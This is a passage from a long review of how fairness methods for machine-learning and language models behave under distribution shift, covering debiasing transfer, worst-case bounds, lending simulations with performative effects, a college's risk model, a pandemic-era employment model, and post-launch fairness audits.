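On Adult, dropping the sex attribute cut the equal opportunity gap by 0.13 under one graph and raised it by 0.09 under another, with almost no difference in F1 score. (The paper's results table doesn't contain these two figures, but it has a similar pair for decision trees, a rise and a fall of 0.06.) On the original Adult records, dropping sex cut the gap by 0.09, so a developer who tested the practice only on those records would conclude that it works.

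Monjezi and colleagues leave the causes of such failures to later work. One possible cause is that a model trained without people's sex has to apply one rule to women and men, and that rule may suit the larger group better. A model given a person's sex can treat the same job or working hours as different evidence for women and men.

They also tested two methods that adjust a trained model's outputs. The first is the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues. The second, calibrated equalized odds, narrows differences in error rates and is meant to keep predicted probabilities accurate within each group. The table gives the change in the equal opportunity gap on the two generated datasets that the search found for logistic regression models. A plus sign means the gap widened.

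| Records | Group-specific cut-offs | Calibrated equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.27 and −0.10 | +0.07 and −0.12 |
| COMPAS | +0.03 and −0.08 | +0.21 and −0.03 |
| Law school | +0.11 and +0.06 | −0.01 and −0.11 |
| Student grades | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.05 and −0.04 |
| Heart disease | +0.25 and +0.03 | +0.02 and −0.03 |

Across these five sets of records and three kinds of model, group-specific cut-offs were robust in 5 of 15 cases and calibrated equalized odds in 2 of 15. The cut-offs counted as robust with all three kinds of model on the student records, but there they never changed the gap by more than 0.03 in either direction, so the method made little difference. They widened the gap on both the law school and the heart disease records. This is less surprising if the cut-offs were set for demographic parity, because such cut-offs can widen an equal opportunity gap even without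 a shift.

The practice that held up best was SelectFpr, a feature selection method that keeps every feature whose link with the outcome passes a significance test. For decision trees and support vector machines, it never changed the gap by more than 0.06. It probably held up because it usually removes few features. By contrast, keeping only the top tenth of the features with logistic regression widened the gap by 0.29 on one version of Adult and narrowed it by 0.44 on another. SelectFpr did less well under label shift, where it widened the gap by 0.12 on the heart disease records and by 0.08 on COMPAS.

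No training setting was reliably fair or unfair. For logistic regression, whether to include a constant term was among the four most influential settings on five of the six datasets under one graph, but on only one of the six under an equivalent graph. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that these settings are robust.

A search for failures like this one shows that they exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. It reports the pair of datasets that disagreed most, out of the thousands that the graphs could generate, and a developer cannot tell how likely a real population is to resemble either one.

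The generated datasets are also less natural than they sound, because some of the shift between them is modelling error. Two equivalent graphs that both fit the same records perfectly would generate the same data. These datasets differ because the method varies the strengths of the influences and assumes they are linear. The graphs also leave out hidden common causes. The printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of by those with a positive outcome. This is probably a slip, but if the experiments used it, a label shift would change the measured gap even when the true positive rates stayed the same.

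### The worst gap within a set distance

An auditor can also calculate the worst case directly. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) find the largest fairness gap that a fixed model could have on any dataset within a chosen distance δ of the one at hand. They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest overall change to the records that would turn one dataset into the other. The size of that change depends on, for example, how much each person's income and debts would have to differ.

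To widen a gap with the least effort, an adversary would move narrowly rejected people in the favoured group just across the decision boundary, and do the opposite with narrowly accepted people in the other group. An algorithm called DRUNE does this by first calculating each person's distance from the boundary, then moving people in order of how much each move widens the gap per unit of effort, until it reaches the limit on total effort.

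For example, suppose 100 applicants are split evenly between two groups, with a demographic parity gap of 6 percentage points. The budget is an average move of 0.01 per applicant, or 1 in total. If the four most useful applicants to move are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the boundary, moving them across it uses the whole budget. Each move changes one group's acceptance rate by 2 points, so the worst gap is 6 + 8 = 14 points.

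Small groups make the worst case much larger. If no one can move further than δ, then

worst gap ≤ source gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller group)

If 2% of people are that close to the boundary, the last term is 4 points when the groups are equal in size, but 20 points when the smaller group is a tenth of the population.

This approach allows the target data to include people unlike anyone in the source data, a case that Chen and colleagues' bounds exclude. But Ehyaei and colleagues rule out any change of group or outcome, so the share of each group with each outcome stays fixed. The worst case therefore leaves out label shift, as in the recession example. The auditor also has to choose δ and decide how large a change in income counts as equal to a year of age.

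The paper's first experiment measures how much gaps vary even without a shift. The team drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from each of eight datasets, including Adult, newer census records and applications for home equity credit, and measured the gaps in each sample. They did this both with a new model for every sample and with a single fixed model. The gaps varied widely in both versions, and the credit applications were among the datasets with the most variation. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because with 500 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, chance alone gives a demographic parity gap a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

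In the second experiment, they trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 credit applications and calculated the worst gap for each at δ = 0.01. This figure usually exceeded the model's gap on the full dataset, as a safe upper estimate should. However, the samples came from that same dataset, so the test shows protection against an unlucky sample but not against a new population. The formal guarantee also requires more than (α/δ)² records, where α depends on the complexity of the model. At δ = 0.01, a sample of 1,000 is enough only if α is below about 0.3, which seems unlikely because the formula for α starts with a factor of 48.

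The experiments did not compare fairness-trained models with untreated ones. An auditor could easily run DRUNE on both, which might show when fairness training has closed the measured gap by moving the decision boundary into a crowded part of the population, where small changes affect many people. But, as with Chen and colleagues' bounds, the model with the smaller worst case could still turn out less fair.

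## Language models debiased on one kind of question and used on others

A credit model makes one kind of decision, but people may use the same language model to screen job applicants, moderate comments and write code. Developers often try to reduce a language model's bias by training it further on a few thousand example prompts. A distribution shift from those examples can be a new task, a new protected attribute, another language or just a new wording. *DeFrame* (2026), for example, uses yes-or-no questions rewritten to ask the opposite, as if a lender asked whether to refuse an applicant instead of whether to accept one.

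The untreated model in these experiments is usually the same language model before debiasing. Its developer has often already given it some general safety training, so the comparison measures only what debiasing adds to that training.

Many studies use the BBQ benchmark, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes. Half of the questions are ambiguous. For example, one describes an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks who is productive. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half include enough information to answer. A model can fail by guessing when the text is ambiguous or by declining to answer when it is clear.

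### Trained on gender, tested on everything else

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on all nine attributes. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

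where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A small β lets the model move further from the original.

The team set aside BBQ's 864 questions about transgender people as a separate category, trained on 3,847 of the other gender questions and kept 961 for testing. Each training question became two pairs, with the right answer against each of the wrong ones. Over all questions, accuracy then rose in every category for every model. Outside gender, the average rise was 13.0 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The paper's own averages are slightly higher because they include the gender questions, even those used in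 training.)

The ambiguous questions gave a less even result. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held out), ambiguous | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity, ambiguous | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Disability, ambiguous | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation, ambiguous | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
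| Physical appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Physical appearance, clear | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |

The paper reports a fall of 2.1 points for Qwen on sexual orientation, but its other figures imply a fall of 0.2, which also fits the reported P value of 1. Physical appearance is therefore the only attribute on which all three models clearly got worse. The falls for sexual orientation and disability were significant only in Llama (P = 0.003 and 0.011), and these two results are weaker evidence because the paper made 27 comparisons.

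This probably happened because training made the models more likely to name a person. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that the original models were too cautious on clear questions, so the change helped there. The models also learned from the gender examples when not to answer, but apparently didn't apply this to questions about weight or looks.

Accuracy doesn't measure a fairness gap, though, because a wrong guess on an ambiguous question counts the same whether it follows a stereotype or contradicts it. Llama may just have guessed more often in both directions. The shift was also mild, since the training and test questions came from the same benchmark and had similar formats, with two answer options in training and three in testing. Paraschou and colleagues warn that this similarity makes it hard to tell learning about fairness apart from learning the format.

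Spillover also appears with other methods. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods on ten models, targeting race, gender, religion and profession one at a time. One method adds an instruction to the prompt, and another edits the model's weights. The other two estimate a "bias direction" in the model's internal activations, for example from the difference between "he is" and "she is", and subtract the component along that direction in one layer or in the last five.

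The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, while scores on untargeted attributes got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests. This sounds alarming, but the score combines two things:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S)/50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 but also lowers coherence to 75, the score falls to 67.5, even though the model is less stereotyped. Three of the four methods reduced S on their own target in fewer than half of their runs, so the study is better evidence that these methods are unreliable than that successful debiasing does harm elsewhere.

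### From sentence pairs to questions and conversations

Changing the task is a harder test than changing the attribute. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to produce the counter-stereotyped continuation, and DPO trained them to prefer it to the stereotyped one. They then tested the models on ambiguous BBQ questions and on the last turn of five-turn conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers without bias.

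| Model | BBQ, untreated | BBQ, fine-tuned | BBQ, DPO | Conversation, untreated | Conversation, fine-tuned | Conversation, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek chat 7B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
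| Qwen 3 8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

On BBQ, fine-tuning made almost no difference to three models and made the other three worse by 3 to 10 points. DPO helped four models and harmed Qwen 3. In conversation, DPO helped all six models, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the harm to Qwen 3. The main results don't include scores on StereoSet itself, so readers can't tell from them whether the training worked there but failed to transfer, or never worked.

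In the best counterexample to spillover, also from these results, DPO on StereoSet's gender examples alone improved BBQ scores about as much as DPO on all of StereoSet's bias types. Differences in scoring may partly explain the disagreement with Paraschou and colleagues. Xu and colleagues named only the two people as options and counted any counter-stereotyped answer as free of bias, so a model choosing between them at random would score 50. Most of those answers would be wrong under the stricter rule.

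Instructions did better than training. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and avoid bias, scores rose for every model on both tests. This is plausible, since an instruction can be added to any new question and isn't fitted to training examples. Another method fine-tunes a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. It raised one BBQ score by 40 points but cut accuracy on a reasoning test by 13 to 34 points.

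An older method fine-tunes a model on copies of sentences with the identity terms swapped. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that this kind of fine-tuning works well on some datasets or categories but generalizes poorly to others.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

The most encouraging evidence of transfer comes from a method that leaves the language model unchanged. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a second, small model to judge whether a reasoning step is biased. They used four Llama models to generate 255,000 reasoning steps on 4,395 BBQ questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these steps as biased.

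To decide a case, a language model generates 32 chains of reasoning. The fairness reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and a chain's score r is the average over its steps. Each chain's vote for its answer has a weight proportional to exp(r/τ). In one case from COMPAS, a chain that treated the defendant's race as irrelevant and ended in "low risk" scored 0.931, while a chain that used race as a risk factor and ended in "high risk" scored 0.699. At τ = 0.2, the first chain has 3.2 times the weight of the second, so eight chains like the first would outvote 24 like the second.

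Hall and colleagues tested the reward model on three tasks very different from BBQ: predicting reoffending on COMPAS, deciding whether to remove online comments, and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The untreated baseline was a plain majority vote over 32 reasoning chains. The comparison is clean because the treatment changes only how the votes are weighted, not the reasoning.

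With Llama 3.2 3B doing the reasoning, the weighting reduced the gaps on all three tasks without a significant loss of accuracy. The largest gap was in comment moderation, between comments mentioning Christians and those mentioning Muslims. The equalized odds gap (the sum of the two differences in error rates) exceeded 60 points and fell by more than 10, but remained very large.

The team then switched to Mistral 7B, which had not produced any of the training data. On the biographies, the gap between women and men shrank by about a third. On COMPAS, the equalized odds gap shrank and accuracy rose by more than 10 points, but the equal opportunity gap was larger than with a plain vote, so by that criterion the method made treatment less fair. The Mistral test also used τ = 0.01, at which the few highest-scoring chains almost entirely determine the answer, so the method did not transfer with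 its settings unchanged.

Transfer also depended on how the reward model was trained. A version that scored whole reasoning chains, using BBQ's own answers as labels, widened both gaps on COMPAS. Those labels reward the correct answer, which on an ambiguous BBQ question is declining to choose, and COMPAS has no such option. Labels on individual reasoning steps probably transfer better because a stereotype in the reasoning looks much the same in any task.

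The step labels are fairly rough, however. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human annotators on 75% of a sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. Corrected for chance agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect), the figures are 0.23 and 0.61, so the paper's description of "substantial agreement" is generous. Hall and colleagues also expect the model to miss bias that appears only in statistical patterns. A chain that never mentions race but relies on something closely correlated with it could score well.

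### Fairness constraints on the reward model

A developer can also build fairness into the reward model that guides the language model's own training. Such a model gives each answer a reward r, learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the probability that it ranks the preferred answer higher is

P = σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARO, a method that adds a constraint to this training. For demographic parity, the average of P in each group must stay within a set tolerance of the average in a reference group. A penalty grows as long as the constraint is violated. Other versions impose equalized odds, or parity among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

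They prove an upper bound on the remaining gap. The bound tightens with more training rounds and more data from the smallest group, but it applies only to the population that supplied the training data, so it guarantees nothing after a shift.

According to a second theorem, a fair reward model leads to a language model at least as fair as one trained with an unconstrained reward, up to a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller group gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the language model, which is not true in general. Suppose P is 75% on every prompt for group A, while for group B it is 50% on half the prompts and nearly 100% on the rest. Both groups average 75%, so the reward is exactly fair. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β on departures from the original model in effect divides each reward difference by β. If β is 0.1 and the original model had no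 preference, the trained model favours the preferred answer almost 100% of the time for group A but still averages 75% for group B. If P is instead 90% on every prompt for group B, the reward has a 15-point gap but the trained model has almost none.

Choi and colleagues tested their method outside its training distribution, although they don't analyse this as a shift. They trained the reward model on PRISM, a collection of preferences grouped by demographic attributes, and used it to choose answers on BBQ. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all nine combinations of model and constraint. With the demographic parity constraint, the score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with little change in accuracy.

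FARO was compared with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the PRISM data or from choosing answers by reward. Comparing FARO with an unconstrained reward model on the same questions would show whether it does.

### Other languages and program code

Debiasing in one language can help in others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that training a model in English to unlearn stereotypes substantially reduced stereotyped answers in every language tested. The size of the effect depended on the language used for unlearning, and it is hard to measure exactly because the original model was more biased in some languages than in others.

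Commercial models still behave differently across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 matching prompts in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, and on some attributes the rate of stereotyped answers differed by up to 12 points between the languages. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) found that with Korean prompts, models could link gender and emotionality several times more strongly than Koreans do when describing themselves. Possible causes include English-centred safety training and English-centred text in the original training data. Neither study tested the models without safety training, so they can't show whether that training helped less in Swahili or Korean, or did harm.

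The only transfer result for program code is small. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) applied a debiasing method trained on one coding benchmark to 32 new tasks, such as allocating housing. Some of the tasks involved attributes absent from the method's training. The share of biased programs fell from 60.0% to 54.4%. With 320 programs, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the method may not have helped.

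## Systems in use and populations that respond to decisions

There is much less evidence about fairness methods from systems in use than from experiments. Some of the closest evidence comes from a public college in Ontario that buys software to predict which new students will complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students the software marks as at risk. The college can't inspect or retrain the vendor's model, so it can do little about unfairness except adjust the predictions afterwards.

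McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such adjustments on the college's records of 168,550 first-semester students. They could not run the adjustments on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on half the records. They used another quarter to set up the adjustments and the remaining 42,138 records to test them. They split the records at random instead of by date, so the test data don't come from a later period. The study therefore shows what the adjustments do without a distribution shift.

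The table shows the results for domestic and international students. A missed student is one who did not complete the programme and whom no adviser contacted, because the model had predicted success.

| Adjustment | Predicted to succeed, domestic | Predicted to succeed, international | Gap (points) | Missed, domestic | Missed, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
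| One new cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 12.2 | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 71.3% | 92.1% | 20.8 | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Flipping predictions with a high "bias score" | 75.6% | 91.2% | 15.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Correcting predictions with a second model | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20.0 | 43.8% | 77.3% |
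| Cut-offs that give every group the same rate | 47.0% | 43.6% | −3.4 | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two of the six adjustments widened the gap they were meant to narrow. As the team had set them up, both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but they already had the more favourable predictions. The rates imply that about 84% of them completed their programmes, compared with 66% of domestic students, which means much of the original gap reflects real outcomes. The second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom advisers would miss rose by 21 percentage points.

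McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of favourable predictions. Relabelling now cut the gap to 8.6 points, although more struggling domestic students went unnoticed than with no adjustment. The other method made no changes. The equal-rate cut-offs came closest to parity, but they marked more than half of all students as at risk. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

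The results for women and men are more worrying, because most audits would count them as a success. Flipping predictions with a high bias score cut the gap in true positive rates from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the gaps in favourable predictions and in missed students also narrowed. But the share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The groups became more equal because the model now missed most of the struggling students in both. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which the figures on a college's dashboard improve while students are no better off, or worse off.

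Some of these figures mean little because they are based on very few students. The smallest group in the test data is the 42 students whose gender was non-binary or unrecorded, and the rates imply that only 18 of them completed their programmes. Three of the adjustments raised this group's true positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student.

### An employment service during the pandemic

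The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real distribution shift for a model in use at Portugal's public employment service. The model helped counsellors judge whether a newly unemployed person was likely to stay out of work for a year or more. Wan, Zejnilović and Lavado ran a pilot there from October 2019 to June 2020, and later checked what had happened to the people the model had rated as low-risk (*How Differential Robustness Creates Disparate Impact*, 2023).

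| Rated low-risk | Long-term unemployed, before the pandemic | Long-term unemployed, during it | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service workers | 38.1% | 78.1% | 40.0 |
| Industry workers | 34.3% | 47.4% | 13.1 |
| Nationals of countries outside the EU and EEA | 39.7% | 79.0% | 39.3 |
| Portuguese nationals | 37.5% | 69.6% | 32.1 |

The gap between service and industry workers grew from about 4 percentage points to 31. These shares measure how many low-risk ratings turned out to be wrong, which a counsellor who relies on the rating needs to know. Wan and colleagues call them false negative rates, but that term usually means the share of long-term unemployed people whom a model rates as low-risk.

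They also compared people with the same risk score before and during the pandemic. The rise was still 8.5 points larger for service workers than for everyone else, and 17.8 points smaller for industry workers. So a change in who registered as unemployed can't explain most of the difference. This was mainly a concept shift, because the same work history led to a different outcome during the pandemic, especially for people in tourism.

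The study tests no fairness intervention, so it can't show whether one would have helped or harmed. But a developer who equalized these error rates on 2019 records would have had a gap of only 4 points to close, and would have seen no sign in those records of the 31-point gap that followed.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Unlike the pandemic, some shifts are caused by the model itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys research on this problem, known as performative prediction. A bank that rates a customer as risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Customers may also change their payment habits to get a better rating. The population produced by a model with parameters θ is written D(θ), and the developer has to find a model that works well on the population it produces.

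Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what this means for a group that a fairness rule is supposed to help. In their lending model, a borrower's credit score rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, a negative number, after default. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

Δ = c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

Rejected applicants keep their scores. The change in a group's average score is therefore

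Δμ = sum over all scores x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

In the paper's simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. A bank that only wants profit will therefore never make a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score, but it will also turn away people with a repayment chance between two thirds and 80%, whom a loan would help on average.

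An invented population shows how demographic parity changes this. Of every 100 minority applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Their expected score changes are +52.5, +7.5 and −60 respectively. Of every 100 majority applicants, 80 have a 90% chance of repaying and 20 have a 40% chance.

| Loans per 100 minority applicants | Average score change in the minority | When the bank lends this much |
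|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | No fairness rule |
| 50 | +12.8 | Demographic parity, minority 30% of applicants |
| 80 | −5.3 | Demographic parity, minority 10% of applicants |

Raising the shared lending rate from 50% to 80% adds good loans in the majority, each earning 0.5 units of profit, and bad loans in the minority, each costing 2 units. With a minority of 10%, the gain from the majority exceeds the loss from the minority (0.9 × 0.5 against 0.1 × 2), so the bank lends to 80% of both groups and the minority's average score falls. With a minority of 30%, the bank stops at 50%, which is the best rate for the minority. As in Lei and colleagues' analysis, parity moves a small group's lending rate towards the rate that suits the large group.

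An audit of the bank's decisions would find no demographic parity gap in either case. The harm shows up later, in the scores.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as having no fairness rule did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion did harm. But in some populations, equal opportunity lowers a group's scores while demographic parity raises them. In others, equal opportunity makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule.

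The case for a fairness rule is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends that group too little without the rule. The paper also suggests choosing the lending rate that most improves the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the invented population, that rate is 50 loans per 100 applicants whatever the size of the minority, as long as the profit limit allows it. But the bank needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower's score.

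### Retraining that doesn't settle

A bank can retrain its model as its customers change, but each new model changes the customers again. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies when this process settles on a model that best fits the population it produces. That model can still be unfair. If a service works badly for a group, some of its members may leave, and the next model then fits the group even less well. In one of the paper's examples, a group disappears altogether.

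Jin and colleagues argue that adding common fairness methods each time a model is retrained can stop the process from settling. The standard guarantee that it will settle requires a training loss that is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a population that doesn't react too strongly to the model. A penalty on the variance of losses between groups can make the loss non-convex. In their example, the original loss has a curvature of 5 everywhere, but a penalty weight of 0.6 lowers the curvature at one point to −0.4. The process may still settle without the guarantee, but the paper reports experiments in which it didn't.

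The second example is about distributionally robust optimization. A model makes a single estimate for two groups whose true values are 1 and −1, and each group grows when the estimate moves towards its true value.

1. Group a starts with 40% of the population. The method raises its weight to 60%, and the estimate becomes 0.2.
2. This attracts more of group a, which grows to 60%. The method now gives group b a weight of 60%, and the estimate becomes −0.2.
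3. Group a falls back to 40%, and the cycle repeats forever.

This example is weaker than it looks because it alternates between finding the worst-case weights for the old estimate and refitting the model. Distributionally robust optimization properly means finding the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that estimate is 0, where the process settles at once. Many practical versions do alternate between the two steps, however, so the cycle is still a real danger for developers who use them.

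The proposed fix is a different penalty. With p as a group's share of the population and L as its average loss, the developer minimizes

overall loss + ρ × (sum over groups of p × L²)

Here ρ sets the strength of the correction. The square of a non-negative convex loss is also convex, so the objective stays convex. The penalty still gives more weight to the group that the model serves worse. At ρ = 1, a group with a loss of 0.4 counts 1.8 times as much as usual in the update, and a group with a loss of 0.2 counts 1.4 times as much. One variant penalizes individual losses, which requires no group labels, and another reweights groups by their losses in the previous round.

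Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with these methods converges if the population reacts weakly enough. A stronger correction (a higher ρ) requires a less reactive population for the guarantee to hold. In a test on real credit records with simulated reactions, the penalty on individual losses cut the gap in loss between age groups from about 0.047 to roughly 0.03, while the other two methods hardly changed it. The theory doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, although a small test on images of handwritten digits was encouraging.

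### When the fairer rule also costs the lender less

Reactions can also work in favour of fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, start with a set of lending rules, each of which minimizes

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing data. On those data, a fairer rule always costs the lender at least as much as a less fair one. They then let each rule change the population and measured its results on the population it had produced.

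The simulation used the same source of credit scores as Liu and colleagues, with 500,000 simulated applicants. Repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150, and rejection lowered it by 50. When unfairness was measured as the rejection rate of the worse-off group, for every λ below about 0.19 there was a larger λ that did at least as well for both the lender and that group, and better for one of them. The cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

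Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the bank almost nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they don't, the bank can refuse them next time. A bank that looks only at existing data overlooks the value of learning whether the applicant will repay.

The trade-off between profit and fairness therefore changed, but under the paper's conditions, a rule with more weight on fairness is still at least as fair as one with less weight after the population has reacted. The main exception resembles the earlier cut-off example. If the aim is equal rejection rates and the disadvantaged group overtakes the other, the gap can widen in the opposite direction. Aiming for equal rejection rates also removed the lender's benefit. It raised the cut-off for white applicants to about 700, and the lender then did best with no weight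 on fairness.

A lender's gain isn't always good for borrowers. In one simulation, credit scores could only fall, and only after a default. A model judged on accuracy improved when it lent to more Black applicants with weak credit, because those who defaulted ended up with scores so low that the model could then correctly reject them.

Liu et al. and Valdrighi et al. reach such different conclusions partly because they measure different things. They also make different assumptions about how rejection affects a credit score. If rejection leaves the score unchanged, a loan helps people whose chance of repaying is above 67%. If rejection lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is better than rejection for anyone above 44%. Liu et al. think that rejection lowers a real credit score only slightly, but it could do more harm in other ways, such as pushing someone towards a more expensive lender. Neither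 group measured how borrowers responded to real decisions, so both results depend on the assumed numbers.

### Audits after launch

Monitoring accuracy is not enough to detect a loss of fairness. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four kinds of model for demographic parity on mortgage records from one part of Boston, then tested them on another part. All four became more accurate, but their demographic parity gaps grew. For logistic regression, accuracy rose from 82% to 92% while the gap grew from 9 to 31 percentage points. The gaps also grew for all four models on census income data. The study had no comparison models trained without the fairness objective, so these results can't show whether fairness training made treatment less fair than it would otherwise have been.

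A single fairness test before launch isn't enough either, because the result can depend on luck or deliberate selection. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression trained for parity had an average gap of 9.2 points over ten random splits of the data, but only 0.8 points on its best split. A company could report that split alone. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports only the one that gave the desired result.

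They argue that rules built on a single measurement miss the problem. Their examples are the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a 2023 executive order on AI that the next administration revoked. Both called for fairness testing but paid too little attention to whether the results would hold up in use. They propose that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis, test on hypothetical populations, and give customers a simple tool to test a model on their own data. Registration makes it harder to choose a data split that happens to make the model look fair, but it doesn't help when the population changes later. Local testing is more useful for that, and a hospital or lender can repeat it.

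An alarm can detect only changes that affect the measure it tracks. A lender can check acceptance rates by group every day. But acceptance rates would have shown little at the employment service, where people with the same records received the same ratings as before and only the outcomes changed. Those outcomes took a year to arrive. A lender also never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't check equal opportunity directly. Wan and colleagues recommend checking continually by group and considering in advance which events would hit one group harder. Long before the data confirmed it, a counsellor could have guessed that a collapse in tourism would make the ratings of hotel staff unreliable.

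Small samples cause false alarms. With 200 decisions per group each month and acceptance rates near 50%, an alarm triggered by a 5-percentage-point gap between the groups' rates would go off about one month in three even if the true gap were zero. With 2,000 decisions per group, it would hardly ever go off by chance.

Retraining a model after an alarm can make it less fair or less accurate if the developer looks at only one measure. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues constructed a loan dataset in which a model was accurate and treated older and younger applicants equally, then changed how age related to income and to the correct decision. The model became less accurate and less fair. Retraining for accuracy produced a model that counted age against applicants and was less fair, while retraining for fairness reduced accuracy. Some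 conflict between the two goals was inevitable because the correct decision in the new data depended on age.

A customer who buys a model may not be able to retrain it. McConvey and colleagues recommend a contract that provides for regular audits, details of the training data, remedies if gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. Many colleges have too little bargaining power to get such terms.

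To decide whether to keep the fairness adjustment after an alarm, a lender can run an unadjusted model in the background without acting on its decisions. This works when the shift comes from outside, as in the pandemic. When the lender's own decisions change the applicants, the lender is testing the unadjusted model on a population that the adjusted model helped to create. To compare the two properly, the lender would need to use them in different branches and follow both sets of customers for several years.

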